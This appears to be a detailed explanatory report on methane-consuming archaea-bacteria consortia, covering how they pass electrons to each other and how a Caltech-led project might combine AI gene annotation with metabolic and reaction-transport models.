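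Even together, the two partners gain very little energy. In natural conditions the reaction releases 20 to 40 kilojoules per mole of methane, according to *Marine Cold Seep ANME‐2/SRB Consortia Produce Their Lipid Biomass From Inorganic Carbon*. Spread over eight electrons, that energy corresponds to only 26 to 52 millivolts, compared with 3 volts in the worked example for the ethylene cell. An equal split would leave each partner 13 to 26 millivolts, and any voltage lost between the cells would reduce that further. Growth is correspondingly slow, and most marine consortia take one to seven months to double.

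The reaction matters for the climate because methane causes about 20% of global warming. *Marine Cold Seep ANME-2/SRB Consortia* estimates that the process consumes about 90% of the methane from marine sediments. *Carbon monoxide metabolism in freshwater anaerobic methanotrophic archaea* gives a lower estimate, a 71% cut in potential emissions from oxygen-free marine sediments, and up to 50% in freshwater wetlands. If both marine figures measure the same thing, nearly three times as much methane would escape under the second. Under either estimate, the microbes consume most of the methane before it reaches the sea.

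### Hydrogen, sulfur or electrons

Electrogenic organisms can move electrons out of their cells. The best studied is *Geobacter*, a bacterium that can grow on electrodes. Whether ANME are electrogenic depends on how they transfer electrons to their partner bacteria. In direct electron transfer, electrons move through molecules or structures that connect the cells. In the older theory, the archaeon uses the electrons to make a small molecule such as hydrogen, which diffuses through the water to the bacterium.

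Tori Hoehler and his co-workers proposed the hydrogen version in 1994, before anyone had seen the consortia under a microscope. Later experiments with hydrogen, formate, acetate and methanol produced no convincing evidence for any of them. *Controls on Interspecies Electron Transport and Size Limitation*, which Orphan wrote with Christof Meile of the project team and others, explains that any such carrier builds up around the cells that make it, and the build-up eventually stops the reaction.

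A short calculation shows how serious this is for hydrogen. One methane molecule would yield four hydrogen molecules, and hydrogen diffuses only from a higher concentration to a lower one. The energy lost per mole of methane is:

loss = 4RT ln(c₁/c₂)

Here c₁ is the hydrogen concentration at the archaeon and c₂ is the concentration at the bacterium. At 4°C, a tenfold difference would use up 21 kilojoules, which is more than the whole reaction yields at the low end of its range. A smaller difference would use less energy but also slow the flow of hydrogen.

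In 2012 another group proposed a third mechanism, in which the archaea do the first part of sulfate reduction and the bacteria live on the sulfur the archaea release. The archaea wouldn't need the bacteria. In *Single cell activity reveals direct electron transfer in methanotrophic consortia*, McGlynn, Chadwick and colleagues worked out what each mechanism should look like inside a consortium.

| Proposed link | Expected pattern of activity |
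|---|---|
| Diffusing chemical | Depends strongly on the consortium's size and on how the cells are arranged |
| Sulfur released by the archaea | Archaea work independently of the bacteria; bacteria do best close to archaea |
| Direct electron transfer | Both partners' activity rises and falls together; position matters much less |

### Measuring activity cell by cell

McGlynn and colleagues, a group at Caltech led by Orphan, published their test of these predictions in 2015:

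1. They collected mud from a methane seep at Hydrate Ridge, off Oregon, at a depth of 600 metres.
2. They kept it at 7°C with methane and with ammonium that contained a heavy form of nitrogen, ¹⁵N. A growing cell builds this nitrogen into its proteins, so the most active cells collect the most.
3. After 20 days they cut the consortia into slices one micrometre thick and used fluorescent probes to tell archaea from bacteria.
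4. They scanned the slices with a narrow beam of ions, which knocks atoms off the surface for an instrument to weigh, and so measured the ¹⁵N in each cell.

The data covered more than 5,000 cells in 62 consortia. A cell's activity showed no significant trend with its distance from the nearest partner or from the surface of the consortium. The group also compared cells next to a partner with cells of the same species that weren't. Of the 95 comparisons with enough cells for a statistical test, only five showed a significant difference.

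This is good evidence against an ordinary diffusing chemical, though slightly weaker than the paper suggests. McGlynn and colleagues describe activity as nearly equal in all cases, but cells with a partner beside them were more active in all five cases where the difference was significant. In one consortium, archaea beside a partner had 75% more ¹⁵N than the others. Many consortia also had fewer than ten cells without an adjacent partner, so the tests could easily have missed modest effects. In the group's computer models, a diffusing carrier could produce an even pattern only if it moved about 1,000 times faster than hydrogen relative to the cells' growth.

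Two further results suggested that electrons pass between the cells. First, the archaea's genomes contain genes for unusually large cytochromes, proteins that hold iron-containing groups called haems. Each haem can take up an electron and pass it on. Second, a stain that reacts with haems darkened the material between the cells.

### Wires that disappear when hydrogen is added

A German group published a different test in the same issue of *Nature*. In *Intercellular wiring enables electron transfer between methanotrophic archaea and bacteria*, Wegener, Krukenberg and colleagues studied heat-loving consortia at 60°C, whose bacterial partner was a species then known as HotSeep-1. They grew this bacterium without ANME by feeding it hydrogen, although one other microbe remained as a minor contaminant.

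HotSeep-1 can live on hydrogen, but the archaea made far too little for hydrogen to be the link between them. When the researchers blocked hydrogen consumption, it built up at 2 to 3 nanomoles per litre per minute, whereas the observed rate of sulfide production would have required about 420. Adding hydrogen to the consortia also suppressed methane consumption until the hydrogen ran out, apparently because the bacteria preferred this easier food and stopped taking electrons from the archaea. Adding sulfur produced no sulfide, which counts against the third mechanism, at least in these consortia.

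Electron microscopy showed a dense network of wire-like structures in the consortia. They were about 10 nanometres thick and 100 to more than 1,000 nanometres long, and seemed to grow from the bacteria towards the archaea. HotSeep-1 cells grown on hydrogen had smooth surfaces and no wires, even where they clumped together. HotSeep-1 also expressed its genes for cytochromes and for pili, which are thin protein fibres, much more strongly in the consortia.

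Wegener and colleagues didn't measure whether the wires conduct electricity. They based their case on the wires' resemblance to those of *Geobacter*, the active genes and the shortage of hydrogen.

### Replacing the bacteria with a chemical

If the archaea release electrons, something other than a bacterium should be able to accept them. In 2016 Orphan's group tested this with AQDS, a soluble compound that accepts two electrons per molecule. The archaea would need four AQDS molecules to consume each molecule of methane.

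The researchers removed the sulfate from seep sediment, then added methane and 50 micromoles of AQDS. Over 21 days at 4°C, the sediment converted about 12.5 micromoles of methane, a quarter of the amount of AQDS added. For the first six days, it consumed methane as fast as it did with sulfate. To check that leftover sulfate wasn't responsible, they added molybdate, which blocks sulfate reduction. Molybdate cut sulfate-driven methane consumption about fivefold but had no effect on the reaction with AQDS.

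Measurements of ¹⁵N in single cells showed which partner was growing. With sulfate, archaea and bacteria took up nitrogen at about the same rate. With AQDS, the archaea grew nearly as fast as with sulfate, doubling in 3.3 months instead of 2.9, while their bacterial partners showed no growth. Without sulfate or AQDS, neither partner grew measurably.

The experiment convincingly separates the two halves of the reaction and shows that the archaea can pass electrons to something other than a bacterium. It reveals less about how electrons reach the bacteria in nature, because a dissolved compound can reach the archaea's surface directly. Results with more natural substitutes were also mixed. Methane consumption stayed high with iron citrate and with humic acids, which form when organic matter decays, but archaea were clearly growing in only 14 of 31 consortia with iron citrate and four of 46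 with humic acids.

### The first electrical measurements

Yu, Xu and colleagues, including Orphan, made the first direct measurements of these consortia's electrical properties, testing three kinds (*Redox conduction facilitates direct interspecies electron transport in anaerobic methanotrophic consortia*, 2025). The main difficulty was getting enough clean material, because sediment interferes with the readings and the cultures had taken years to grow. The team needed only a tenth of a millilitre per test, which they dried onto a chip with pairs of tiny electrodes five micrometres apart.

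| Sample | Mean conductance (microsiemens) | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| *Geobacter* film grown on an electrode | 600 | 3 |
| ANME-1 with *Desulfofervidus* (HotSeep-1) | 32 | 8 |
| ANME-2a with Seep-SRB1 | 14 | 2 |
| ANME-2a and 2c with Seep-SRB1 and 2 | 2 | 5 |
| *Geobacter* grown without an electrode | 0.042 | 2 |

The consortia's mean conductances are between 19 and 300 times lower than that of electrogenic *Geobacter*, so Yu and colleagues overstate the similarity when they call the two close. The means are also about 50 to 760 times higher than for *Geobacter* that did not need an electrode. The figures depend partly on how thickly each sample covered the chip, so small differences between them mean little.

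The most useful result came from living consortia pressed wet onto the same chip. The team swept the voltage of one electrode while holding its neighbour's fixed. The current between them peaked at the voltage at which molecules in the consortia take up and release electrons, whereas in a metal it would rise steadily with the voltage difference. Such a peak is characteristic of redox conduction, in which electrons hop from one molecule to the next. The electrons crossed a gap of five micrometres, which is wide enough to link neighbouring cells but much shorter than the largest consortia.

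### What the conductive matrix might be made of

Caltech says that the microbes pass electrons through "a conductive matrix". Researchers have suggested several materials for it, and the 2025 measurements made some much less likely:

- **Pili that conduct like metal.** These were a natural reading of the 2015 images, but the peak in the current doesn't fit them.
- **Amorphous carbon.** ANME can make this disordered form of carbon. It should survive heat and air, but the consortia lost their conductance within a day of exposure to either.
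- **Small dissolved molecules.** Repeated washing should have removed them, and the consortia still conducted. Yu and colleagues don't fully exclude a contribution, but the leading candidate has turned up in only one kind of consortium.
- **Cytochromes.** They fit the current peak, the damage from heat and air, and the genomes.

Cytochromes are now clearly the leading candidates for carrying the electrons, but nobody has shown which ones do so in marine consortia. *Anaerobic oxidation of methane supports a minimal microbial community*, a 2026 study of a mud volcano community, still says only that the partners "seem to rely" on direct electron transfer.

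The measured voltages are also hard to explain. On the standard scale, electrons leave methane at about −245 millivolts and reach sulfate at about −220, but the carriers in the consortia had midpoint voltages between +24 and +94. Electrons would move easily from methane to such carriers, but not from the carriers to sulfate. A carrier's working voltage drops as more of its copies fill with electrons, but a simple one-electron carrier with a midpoint of +28 millivolts would need about 15,000 full copies for every empty one to reach −220 at 25°C. Yu and colleagues therefore suggest that cytochromes with many haems work over an unusually wide range of voltages. That is plausible, since some ANME cytochromes have more than 80 haems, but nobody has measured the range for these proteins.

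The most detailed description of an ANME wire comes from a freshwater species that needs no bacterial partner. In *Electrode-associated growth reveals structure of OmcZ-type cytochrome nanowires in anaerobic methanotrophic archaea*, Wissink, Shen and colleagues (2026) grew it on electrodes, where it reached up to 95.8% of the community. Its surface carried filaments built from a single cytochrome, with eight haems per unit in a nearly straight chain. The researchers inferred high conductivity from the close spacing of the haems but didn't measure it.

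These wires may not explain how the marine consortia conduct electrons. Genes for this type of cytochrome are fairly common in ANME-2, rare in ANME-1 and absent from the ANME-3 genomes examined. Yet the ANME-1 consortia had the highest conductance of the three that Yu and colleagues tested, so they probably use a different cytochrome, perhaps one from the bacteria.

### Why a list of genes is not enough

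Biologists usually learn what a gene does by growing an organism alone and changing its genes or its food. They can't do this with ANME. Nobody had isolated any ANME lineage in pure culture when Orphan and others reconstructed 28 ANME genomes from environmental samples and sorted consortia.

A genome also doesn't show which of its abilities a cell is using. The freshwater species has genes for 39 cytochromes with several haems, but one protein dominated on the electrode, and in the surrounding liquid the next most abundant was 20 times scarcer. Similarly, the genes for the methane pathway don't by themselves show whether a cell is making or consuming methane.

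A cell's position in a consortium can also affect its activity. *Experimentally-validated correlation analysis reveals new anaerobic methane oxidation partnerships* reports that some archaea deep inside a consortium took up more nitrogen gas than those near the surface. In another consortium, the bacteria took up most of the nitrogen gas. General growth barely depended on position in the 2015 experiment, so a model would have to treat activities such as growth and nitrogen uptake separately.

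Genes can still provide clues about how the partners depend on each other. *Adaptation of sulfate reducing bacteria to methane-fueled syntrophy* (2023) found that some bacterial partners of ANME-2a lack the genes to make vitamin B12, which suggests that they get it from the archaea. But these clues don't predict how fast either partner will work in a particular patch of mud.

### What makes a phenotype emergent

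The project's title refers to "emerging microbial phenotypes", a term Caltech doesn't define. It could reasonably mean traits that appear only when organisms interact in particular surroundings, which would include consuming methane with sulfate.

Researchers can also test the definition on a single bacterial cell. Dekas, Connon and colleagues (2015) found in *Activity and interactions of methane seep microorganisms* that bacteria attached to ANME took up no detectable labelled ammonium without methane. The bacteria can't use methane, so it must affect them through the archaea. Their genes are the same with or without methane, but they grow only when the archaea have it to consume.

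The bacteria need more than an active neighbour to grow, though. In the AQDS experiment, the archaea grew well but the bacteria beside them were idle, because the bacteria had no sulfate and the electrons were going elsewhere. The bacterium's growth depends on the archaeon, the methane, the sulfate and the path of the electrons, so a useful model would need to include all four.

It is harder to tell whether HotSeep-1's wires are emergent. The bacterium makes them when it grows with ANME but not when it grows on hydrogen, which suggests that they are. But adding hydrogen to intact consortia also reduced the activity of the genes for pili and cytochromes, even though the archaea were still there. The bacterium may therefore be responding to a lack of hydrogen, as many microbes change their behaviour with their food. Growing it alone on an electrode that supplies electrons could help to show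 whether it needs the archaea to make the wires.

The freshwater species shows that a community's history can also matter. Before its time on the electrode, the culture consumed methane faster with nitrate than with an iron mineral. After 289 days on the electrode, it readily used the iron mineral but didn't start consuming methane with nitrate again during an eight-day test, although the archaea's genome hadn't changed. Wissink and colleagues suggest that the archaea switch back slowly, or that they had lost the bacteria that used to remove toxic nitrite. The change would be emergent only under the second explanation.

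### Possible uses

Besides nanomaterials and synthetic microbial systems, Orphan mentions industrial processes and geoengineering as possible uses of microbial chemistry more generally. These are hopes for later work, and the team hasn't promised any of them within nine months.

The freshwater wires are an encouraging model for nanomaterials because they stay separate at nearly neutral pH, whereas the related *Geobacter* wires tend to clump. The marine consortia are less promising as they are, because a day in air destroys their conductance. A practical material would probably need a sturdier protein or a sealed device.

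Synthetic microbial systems might combine one species that releases electrons with another that uses them to make a product. The freshwater archaea turned about 93% of the electrons available from methane into current. Slow growth is a larger obstacle to industrial use than inefficiency. Growing a gram of microbes into a kilogram takes ten doublings, which would take nearly two years for the heat-loving consortia, which double every 68 days. The freshwater species doubles in about 5.5 days at 30°C and would need about eight weeks.

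Electron transfer may also be useful to microbes very different from ANME. In 2015 Orphan predicted that direct transfer between species would prove "more common than is currently recognized", according to Caltech's *Flowing Electrons Help Ocean Microbes Gulp Methane*. More recently, *Electrogenic CH4 oxidation on a bioanode* reported a methane-dependent current from a community rich in *Methylobacter*, a bacterium that normally needs oxygen to consume methane. Its genes suggest that it can also release electrons, but other microbes were present, so the evidence that *Methylobacter* produced the current is still indirect.

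## Predicting microbial behaviour from genes and surroundings

According to Caltech, current predictions of how microbes behave in real settings rely almost entirely on which genes are present in a sample. Orphan's team wants to use AI to help develop dynamic models that also include the interactions between microbes and the conditions around them.

Predicting microbial behaviour from DNA probably takes three steps. Dayhoff Labs would use AI to work out what each gene's protein does. Christopher Henry of Argonne would model what cells with those proteins can make and consume. Christof Meile of the University of Georgia would model how chemicals and electrons move between the cells and through their surroundings. Caltech has announced Dayhoff's task but describes Henry and Meile only as modelling experts, so their roles here are inferred from their earlier work.

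### Inferring a protein's function

To annotate a new gene, software translates its DNA into the protein's sequence of amino acids and searches a database for similar sequences, usually with a program called BLAST. If the closest match is an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction) with a known function, the software gives the new protein the same label. This works because proteins with similar sequences usually come from a common ancestor and often still do the same job.

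Databases label an enzyme's reaction with an Enzyme Commission (EC) number, a four-part code that runs from general to specific. In EC 2.7.1.92, the 2 means that the enzyme transfers a chemical group, the 7 means that the group contains phosphorus, and the 1 means that the group goes to an alcohol. The 92 identifies the target as a particular sugar acid.

Most protein function labels are copied from other labels. Estimates of how many proteins in UniProt, the most widely used function database, are linked to experimental data range from less than 0.5% to 15%, according to *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues, 2025). In any given genome, 30% to 70% of the proteins have no assigned function.

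*Domain-aware enzyme classification via multiple instance learning* explains that similarity searches often miss distantly related enzymes that catalyse the same reaction. They also fail to distinguish close relatives that have different functions. When a gene duplicates, a few amino acid changes can give one copy a new function while most of its sequence remains similar to the original. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues cite work in which such errors affected up to 80% of the members of a protein family. These errors can then spread to later annotations.

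AI can help with the distant relatives. A protein language model trains on millions of sequences, usually by predicting hidden amino acids. It learns which patterns tend to occur together and turns each protein into a list of numbers called an embedding. A smaller model then learns to match embeddings with functions, using enzymes that researchers have already tested. Structure-prediction models such as AlphaFold instead predict a protein's three-dimensional shape, which can help because two proteins can keep the same shape and reaction site long after their sequences have diverged.

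Some of these tools suit microbes that nobody can grow. Zheng, Li and colleagues present FEDKEA, a tool for annotating enzymes in metagenomes, the mixed DNA of whole communities, in *Large language models enhance annotation of enzymes in metagenomes*. Broad enzyme labels may be enough for part of this work. *Predicting Functional Diversity Within Enzyme Families* calls them extremely valuable for predicting what a community's metabolism can do, but too coarse to identify an enzyme's exact role.

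Some of the most important proteins in Orphan's consortia may have no useful EC number, because an EC number describes a reaction and a cytochrome in the conductive matrix between the cells may only pass electrons along. Software can recognise such cytochromes fairly easily, because haems attach to a short, standard pattern of amino acids. It is much harder to tell which of a species' many cytochromes carries electrons out of the cell, at what voltage, and to which partner. Caltech hasn't said whether Dayhoff's pipeline will try to answer these questions.

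### How often AI annotations are right

De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues checked 453 functions that the AI model DeepECTransformer had predicted for poorly understood proteins in the well-studied bacterium *Escherichia coli*. They compared each prediction with databases, published experiments and neighbouring genes.

| Result of the check | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Correct, but already in the database | 136 |
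| Correct, but less specific than the existing label | 27 |
| Correct and missing from the database | 3 |
| Impossible to confirm or refute | 42 |
| Contradicted by published evidence | 119 |
| Same label wrongly repeated on many proteins | 126 |

More than half of the predictions were wrong. Most of the correct ones added no new information, and many had been in the model's training data. Of the 290 predictions that a person had to investigate, only three were right.

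These figures don't give the error rate for a whole genome, because the test covered only proteins that other methods had struggled to label. The model made some mistakes that a human annotator would have noticed. It predicted that one protein makes mycothiol, which *E. coli* doesn't produce. It also labelled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, a kind of sensor, although none of them resembles one. The model apparently fell back on labels that were common in its training data.

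A laboratory test can also mislead. The researchers who built the model had shown that the protein YciO could carry out the predicted reaction in a test tube, but about 20,000 times more slowly than the enzyme that does this job in the cell. Experiments in living cells show that YciO has some other role. An annotation for Orphan's project has to describe what a protein does in the consortium, which is harder to establish than what it can do alone.

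The study also found that correct predictions depended strongly on a few positions in the protein, often at the site of the reaction. Wrong predictions had no such focus, so its absence may signal an error. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues want each prediction to come with an estimate of its uncertainty.

Mahood, Komorníková and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks and Models for Enzyme Specificity Prediction*, tested a different skill, picking the right enzyme from many close relatives. They used cytochrome P450s, a large family of enzymes that add oxygen to other molecules. (These are not the cytochromes that carry electrons between Orphan's microbes.) They collected 2,922 reactions and set aside 45 whose enzymes and starting chemicals differed substantially from the rest. For each of those 45, four AI models ranked all the P450s in the species where the reaction occurs.

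Only one of the four, EnzymeCAGE, consistently did better than simple BLAST searches. For 39 of the 45 reactions, its original training data had included the enzyme or the starting chemical, and its performance fell when the researchers retrained it on their own data. The other models improved with retraining. The most promising result came from a classifier that used the internal representations of Boltz, an AI model that predicts the structure of a protein together with the molecule it binds. This classifier consistently beat BLAST.

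Two of the models also did poorly on other enzyme families. When the researchers pooled all the enzyme-chemical pairs, the models scored close to random. For a single enzyme, they ranked a chemical that reacts above one that doesn't about 67% to 74% of the time, on average, but many of the top-ranked chemicals were still wrong.

Better model designs may not be enough to fix this. In a Caltech doctoral thesis on enzymes, Long (2026) argues that the main obstacle is a shortage of reliable experimental labels to train on. The shortage is especially severe for ANME because nobody has a pure culture in which to test their genes.

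### What is public about Dayhoff Labs' pipeline

Caltech says the pipeline should improve gene annotation in the team's datasets and make the annotations more useful in the context of the microbes' environments. Dayhoff Labs has not published a description of the pipeline. The closest public work is Horizyn-1, a model for matching enzymes with reactions, which Rocks, Truong and colleagues, including Joshua Goldford, describe in the 2026 paper *Dual-encoder contrastive learning accelerates enzyme discovery*. The company hasn't said whether Horizyn is part of the pipeline.

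The code and documentation for Dayhoff Labs' *Horizyn* show how it works:

1. Software turns a reaction into a fingerprint of 2,048 numbers, which describes the molecules and how they change.
2. A protein language model turns each protein into 1,024 numbers.
3. Two small neural networks convert the fingerprint and the protein's numbers into lists of 512 numbers each.
4. Training adjusts the networks so that the lists for an enzyme and its reaction are similar, while the lists for mismatched pairs are not.
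5. For a new reaction, the software ranks proteins by how similar their lists are to the reaction's.

For over 75% of the test reactions, the top 100 results included an enzyme with the right activity. According to Dayhoff Labs, the top result is correct about 32% of the time. If each search covered all of the roughly 216,000 proteins supplied with the code, narrowing them to 100 would be very helpful to a laboratory that can test 100 enzymes. It would be much less helpful for automatic annotation, which needs one answer per gene and can't test the candidates.

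Annotation also starts from the protein and looks for its reaction, the reverse of a typical Horizyn search. The model's similarity score could work in both directions, and the researchers used Horizyn to predict extra reactions for enzymes, including some that nobody had characterised. They confirmed some of Horizyn's predictions in the laboratory, which is stronger evidence than a benchmark alone.

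Further training on fewer than ten reactions greatly improved Horizyn's results for some poorly represented types of reaction. A few careful experiments on ANME enzymes might therefore help a lot, if the pipeline works in a similar way. Each doubling of the training data also brought roughly the same gain in performance. Anyone may use the code for non-commercial research, so outside scientists can test at least this part of the company's technology.

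### From enzymes to what a cell can do

A metabolic model lists the chemical reactions that a cell's genes allow. The usual way to calculate with such a list is flux balance analysis, which finds a rate, or flux, for every reaction:

maximise c·v, subject to Sv = 0 and v(min) ≤ v ≤ v(max)

Here v is the list of fluxes. S is a table with a row for each substance and a column for each reaction, and each entry is the amount of that substance the reaction makes or uses. Sv = 0 means that the cell makes every internal substance as fast as it uses it. The limits v(min) and v(max) reflect constraints such as the amount of food available. The list c defines the goal, which is often growth.

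A tiny model of an ANME cell needs only two fluxes, methane uptake (m) and the transfer of electrons to the bacterial partner (e). Each methane molecule releases eight electrons, so the balance is:

8m − e = 0

Suppose the cell consumes as much methane as it can, up to 10 units. If its partner accepts every electron, the cell takes in 10 units of methane and releases 80 electrons. If the partner can accept only 60, the balance limits methane uptake to 60 ÷ 8 = 7.5 units. The archaeon then consumes a quarter less methane with the same genes. More methane wouldn't raise its uptake, but if the partner could accept eight more electrons, uptake would rise by one unit.

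The method needs no measurements of how fast each enzyme works, which makes it practical for microbes that are hard to study. The first such model of *E. coli* appeared three years after its genome, according to *Insights from 20 years of bacterial genome sequencing*. But the predictions depend on the goal the modeller chooses. For a consortium, the modeller must decide whether to maximise the growth of the archaea, the bacteria or both, and the microbes may not maximise anything. The basic method also ignores energy, so it can include reactions that would run in the wrong direction under real conditions.

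ModelSEED, which Henry helped create, builds such models automatically. It annotates the genome, looks up the reactions that match the annotations, and adds any missing reactions the model needs to grow on a chosen food. This can take less than ten minutes, according to *A systematic assessment of current genome-scale metabolic reconstruction tools*. Researchers can run ModelSEED on KBase, an open online platform for analysing microbes, plants and their communities. Berkeley Lab leads KBase in partnership with three other national laboratories, including Argonne, where Henry works. KBase has more than 160 applications, which take users from raw DNA readings to a working model, according to *State-of the-Art Constraint-Based Modeling of Microbial Metabolism*.

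A model built quickly can still be inaccurate. *Applications of genome-scale metabolic models to investigate microbial metabolic adaptations* points out that a draft model is only as good as its annotation. If a microbe grows alone, researchers can check the model by comparing its predictions with the microbe's growth on many different foods. *Fast automated reconstruction of genome-scale metabolic models for microbial species and communities* reports such comparisons for *E. coli* and four other bacteria. Researchers can't check a model of ANME this way because ANME don't grow alone.

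Models made from genomes may also miss differences between places. In *Microbial communities and metabolic functions vary with spatial heterogeneity in cold-seep carbonates*, models of microbes from methane seeps showed a trade-off between competing for food and cooperating, but no clear differences between regions. Adding local chemistry to the models and improving genome annotation could help.

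*Exploring Energy Conservation in Sulphate‐Dependent Anaerobic Methane‐Oxidising Consortia Through Metabolic Modelling* (Bowman, Jensvold and Jin, 2025) accounts for the energy that flux balance analysis leaves out. Its model covers both partners and calculates how fast each enzyme works and how much energy each reaction releases. Under typical laboratory conditions, the two partners share 38.6 kilojoules per mole of methane, of which the archaea get 18.2 and the bacteria 20.4. Each partner makes about 0.23 molecules of ATP, which cells use to power their work, for every molecule of methane or sulfate it processes. About 60% of the available energy ends up in ATP.

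In the model, the small amount of available energy limits methane consumption to about half the speed it would otherwise reach, and sulfate reduction to 84%. Two of the archaeon's enzymes account for most of the control over its rate. These results suggest which annotations and measurements matter most.

Some of the agreement with experiments is weaker evidence than it looks. The model predicts that the enzyme that first acts on methane makes up 12% of the archaeon's protein, close to the measured 7% to 10%. But Bowman and colleagues had capped the enzyme's share at 12%, so the prediction is just their upper limit. They also assumed that the partners make ATP at equal rates, so the nearly equal yields are not an independent finding. The predicted amounts of two bacterial enzymes, 7.0% and 3.4%, are better evidence, since the measured amounts were about 8% and 4%.

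### How chemicals and electrons move between cells

A metabolic model treats a cell's surroundings as given. A reaction-transport model calculates them. In one dimension, the basic equation for a dissolved substance is:

∂c/∂t = D ∂²c/∂x² − u ∂c/∂x + R

The left side is how fast the concentration c changes over time t at position x. The D term describes diffusion, and the u term describes flow at speed u, such as water seeping up through mud. R is the rate at which reactions add the substance, and is negative where microbes consume it. In sediment, modellers also account for the space that solid grains take up.

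Sulfate diffuses 20 micrometres through water in about 0.3 seconds, but takes about three months to diffuse 10 centimetres. A consortium therefore gets fresh sulfate almost at once from the water beside it, while the supply deeper in the mud may depend on conditions months earlier. A model that covers both has to work across these scales of time and distance.

Meile has modelled these consortia since at least 2008, when *Constraints on mechanisms and rates of anaerobic oxidation of methane* (Orcutt and Meile, 2008) simulated how the archaea and bacteria interact. *Microbial interactions in the anaerobic oxidation of methane* (He, Chadwick and colleagues, 2019), which Meile and Orphan co-authored, compared the three proposed links between the partners and found that direct electron transfer could reproduce both the measured rates and the pattern of activity.

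Earlier experiments had found that distance from the partner had no significant effect on activity, but they used fairly small consortia. For *Controls on Interspecies Electron Transport and Size Limitation* (2021), Orphan, Meile and their colleagues studied an unusually large one, more than 50 micrometres across, from a methane seep off Costa Rica. Bacteria covered only part of its archaeal core, so some archaea at the surface had plenty of methane but were far from any bacteria. These archaea were the least active, so distance from the partner mattered more than methane supply. Across the consortium, distance explained 69% of the variation in activity among the archaea and 27% among the bacteria.

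The team then built a reaction-transport model to explain the decline. Its rate for the archaea has this form, in simplified notation:

rate = k × [CH₄]/(K + [CH₄]) × [M] × f

The constant k sets the basic speed. The fraction with [CH₄], the methane concentration, rises towards 1 as methane becomes plentiful, and K is the concentration at which it reaches one half. [M] is the concentration of electron carriers with room for another electron. The factor f falls from 1 to 0 as the cell runs short of energy:

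f = 1 − exp[−nF(V − V₀)/RT]

V is the voltage left for the cell after losses, and V₀, about 13 millivolts, is the minimum it needs to make ATP. n is the number of electrons, which is eight, and F, R and T are Faraday's constant, the gas constant and the temperature. If V drops below V₀, the model sets f to zero.

Each partner starts with about 36 millivolts. Moving electrons between a cell and the conductive matrix uses up to 13 millivolts, and this loss matters most within about 8 micrometres of the partner. Farther away, the main loss comes from the electrical resistance of the matrix and reaches about 20 millivolts. At the experiment's temperature of 4°C, the available energy limits a cell with 23 millivolts left to about 96% of full speed, and one with 15 millivolts to about half speed. A cell with 13 millivolts left stops working.

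In simulations of large consortia with the two species in separate clusters, activity fell by more than 70% over the first 15 micrometres from the partner species for bacteria, and over the first 30 micrometres for archaea. Some bacteria stayed active up to about 30 micrometres away. Larger consortia should therefore mix the species more finely or split apart. The size of each single-species cluster matters more than the consortium's overall size, because methane and sulfate concentrations hardly varied inside even a large consortium.

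The model best matched the measurements when 92.5% of the electrons travelled through the matrix and a small molecule diffusing between the cells carried the other 7.5%. When less than about 90% went through the matrix, this molecule built up and methane consumption stopped. The model uses formate to represent the molecule, which nobody has identified and which may not exist.

The model also did well on a smaller consortium from earlier work, with a radius of 5 micrometres, even though the researchers didn't adjust its rate constants. This is encouraging, but the measurements come from very few consortia, and several of the model's inputs are guesses. It assumes 64 conductive connections per cell and takes its electrical conductivity from studies of other microbes. Activity dropped drastically when the conductivity was cut to a tenth of that value, and no longer depended on distance when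 it was raised tenfold.

The assumed energy supply is also higher than usual. Thirty-six millivolts for each partner corresponds to about 55 kilojoules per mole of methane, compared with 20 to 40 under typical natural conditions. With less energy, the cells could tolerate only smaller losses, so the maximum distance would probably be shorter. Yu and colleagues have since measured how well such consortia conduct electricity. Their results could replace one of the guesses, but someone would first have to correct for the unknown thickness of each sample.

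### Joining the parts

The reaction-transport model needs to know how fast each cell consumes and releases chemicals, which a metabolic model can calculate. The metabolic model needs limits on food and electron transfer, which the reaction-transport model can supply. A computer could alternate between them:

1. The reaction-transport model gives the methane, sulfate and electron-carrying capacity at each cell.
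2. The metabolic model uses these as limits and calculates what the cell consumes, releases and has left for growth.
3. The reaction-transport model moves the chemicals and electrons forward by a short time and updates the conditions.
4. The computer returns to step 1.

This would make the combined model dynamic, although flux balance analysis itself does not represent time. The archaeon could consume 10 units of methane if its partner accepted 80 electrons. If it sat so far from the bacteria that the matrix could carry only 24 electrons, its uptake would fall to 3 units.

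To scale up from a consortium to a whole layer of sediment, researchers could run the small-scale model under many conditions, summarise the results as a rate for each mixture of methane and sulfate, and use that rate as R in a sediment model. An AI model trained to imitate the slow calculations could give nearly the same answers much faster. *Gene-Based Modeling of Methane Oxidation in Coastal Sediments* describes a sediment model that already includes the growth of methane-consuming microbes. Growth matters most after a disturbance, because slow-growing microbes take a long time to recover. Such models would predict better with more accurate cell counts, growth rates and death rates.

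The table separates what the team has announced from what its members' earlier work suggests.

| Link in the chain | Likely contributor | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves gene annotations in the team's data | Dayhoff Labs | Announced |
| Dynamic models of microbes and their surroundings | Henry and Meile | Announced, but not the methods |
| Annotations feed a metabolic model | Henry | Inferred |
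| The metabolic model sets rates in a reaction-transport model | Henry and Meile | Inferred |
| Results for consortia feed a sediment model | Meile | Inferred; the title says "Across Scales" without naming them |
| AI imitates slow calculations | Unknown | A possibility only |

DOE previously funded "Cell to Ecosystem", a project in which Orphan worked with Henry and with Robert Hettich of Oak Ridge National Laboratory to study how methane-consuming consortia in sediment, and the viruses that attack them, affect the cycling of methane and nutrients. Orphan has worked with both Henry and Meile before, but combining their methods seems to be new. Nine months is a short time to connect software that different groups built for different purposes.

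### How a wrong annotation would spread

If the annotation software wrongly labelled one of the archaeon's proteins as a hydrogenase, an enzyme that can turn electrons into hydrogen gas, the metabolic model could overestimate methane uptake by one-third. In the example with room for only 60 electrons, the model could let the archaeon release the other 20 as ten molecules of hydrogen, which would raise methane uptake from 7.5 units back to 10. The reaction-transport model would then spread this hydrogen to bacteria that the matrix can't reach, and might wrongly predict that much larger clusters could survive, even though every calculation after the annotation was correct.

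A missing label can be harder to notice. If the software fails to label an enzyme in the methane pathway, the metabolic model can't simulate methane consumption. Gap-filling may then add the reaction from a database, which repairs the model but hides the mistake. Gap-filling could also add a reaction that the cell can't perform.

Small error rates add up along a pathway. ANME break down methane in seven main steps. If each label independently had a 90% chance of being right, there would be only a 48% chance that all seven were right. The real chance should be much higher, because biologists know the matching enzymes from methane-making archaea well. The risk of error is greater for the proteins that move electrons between species.

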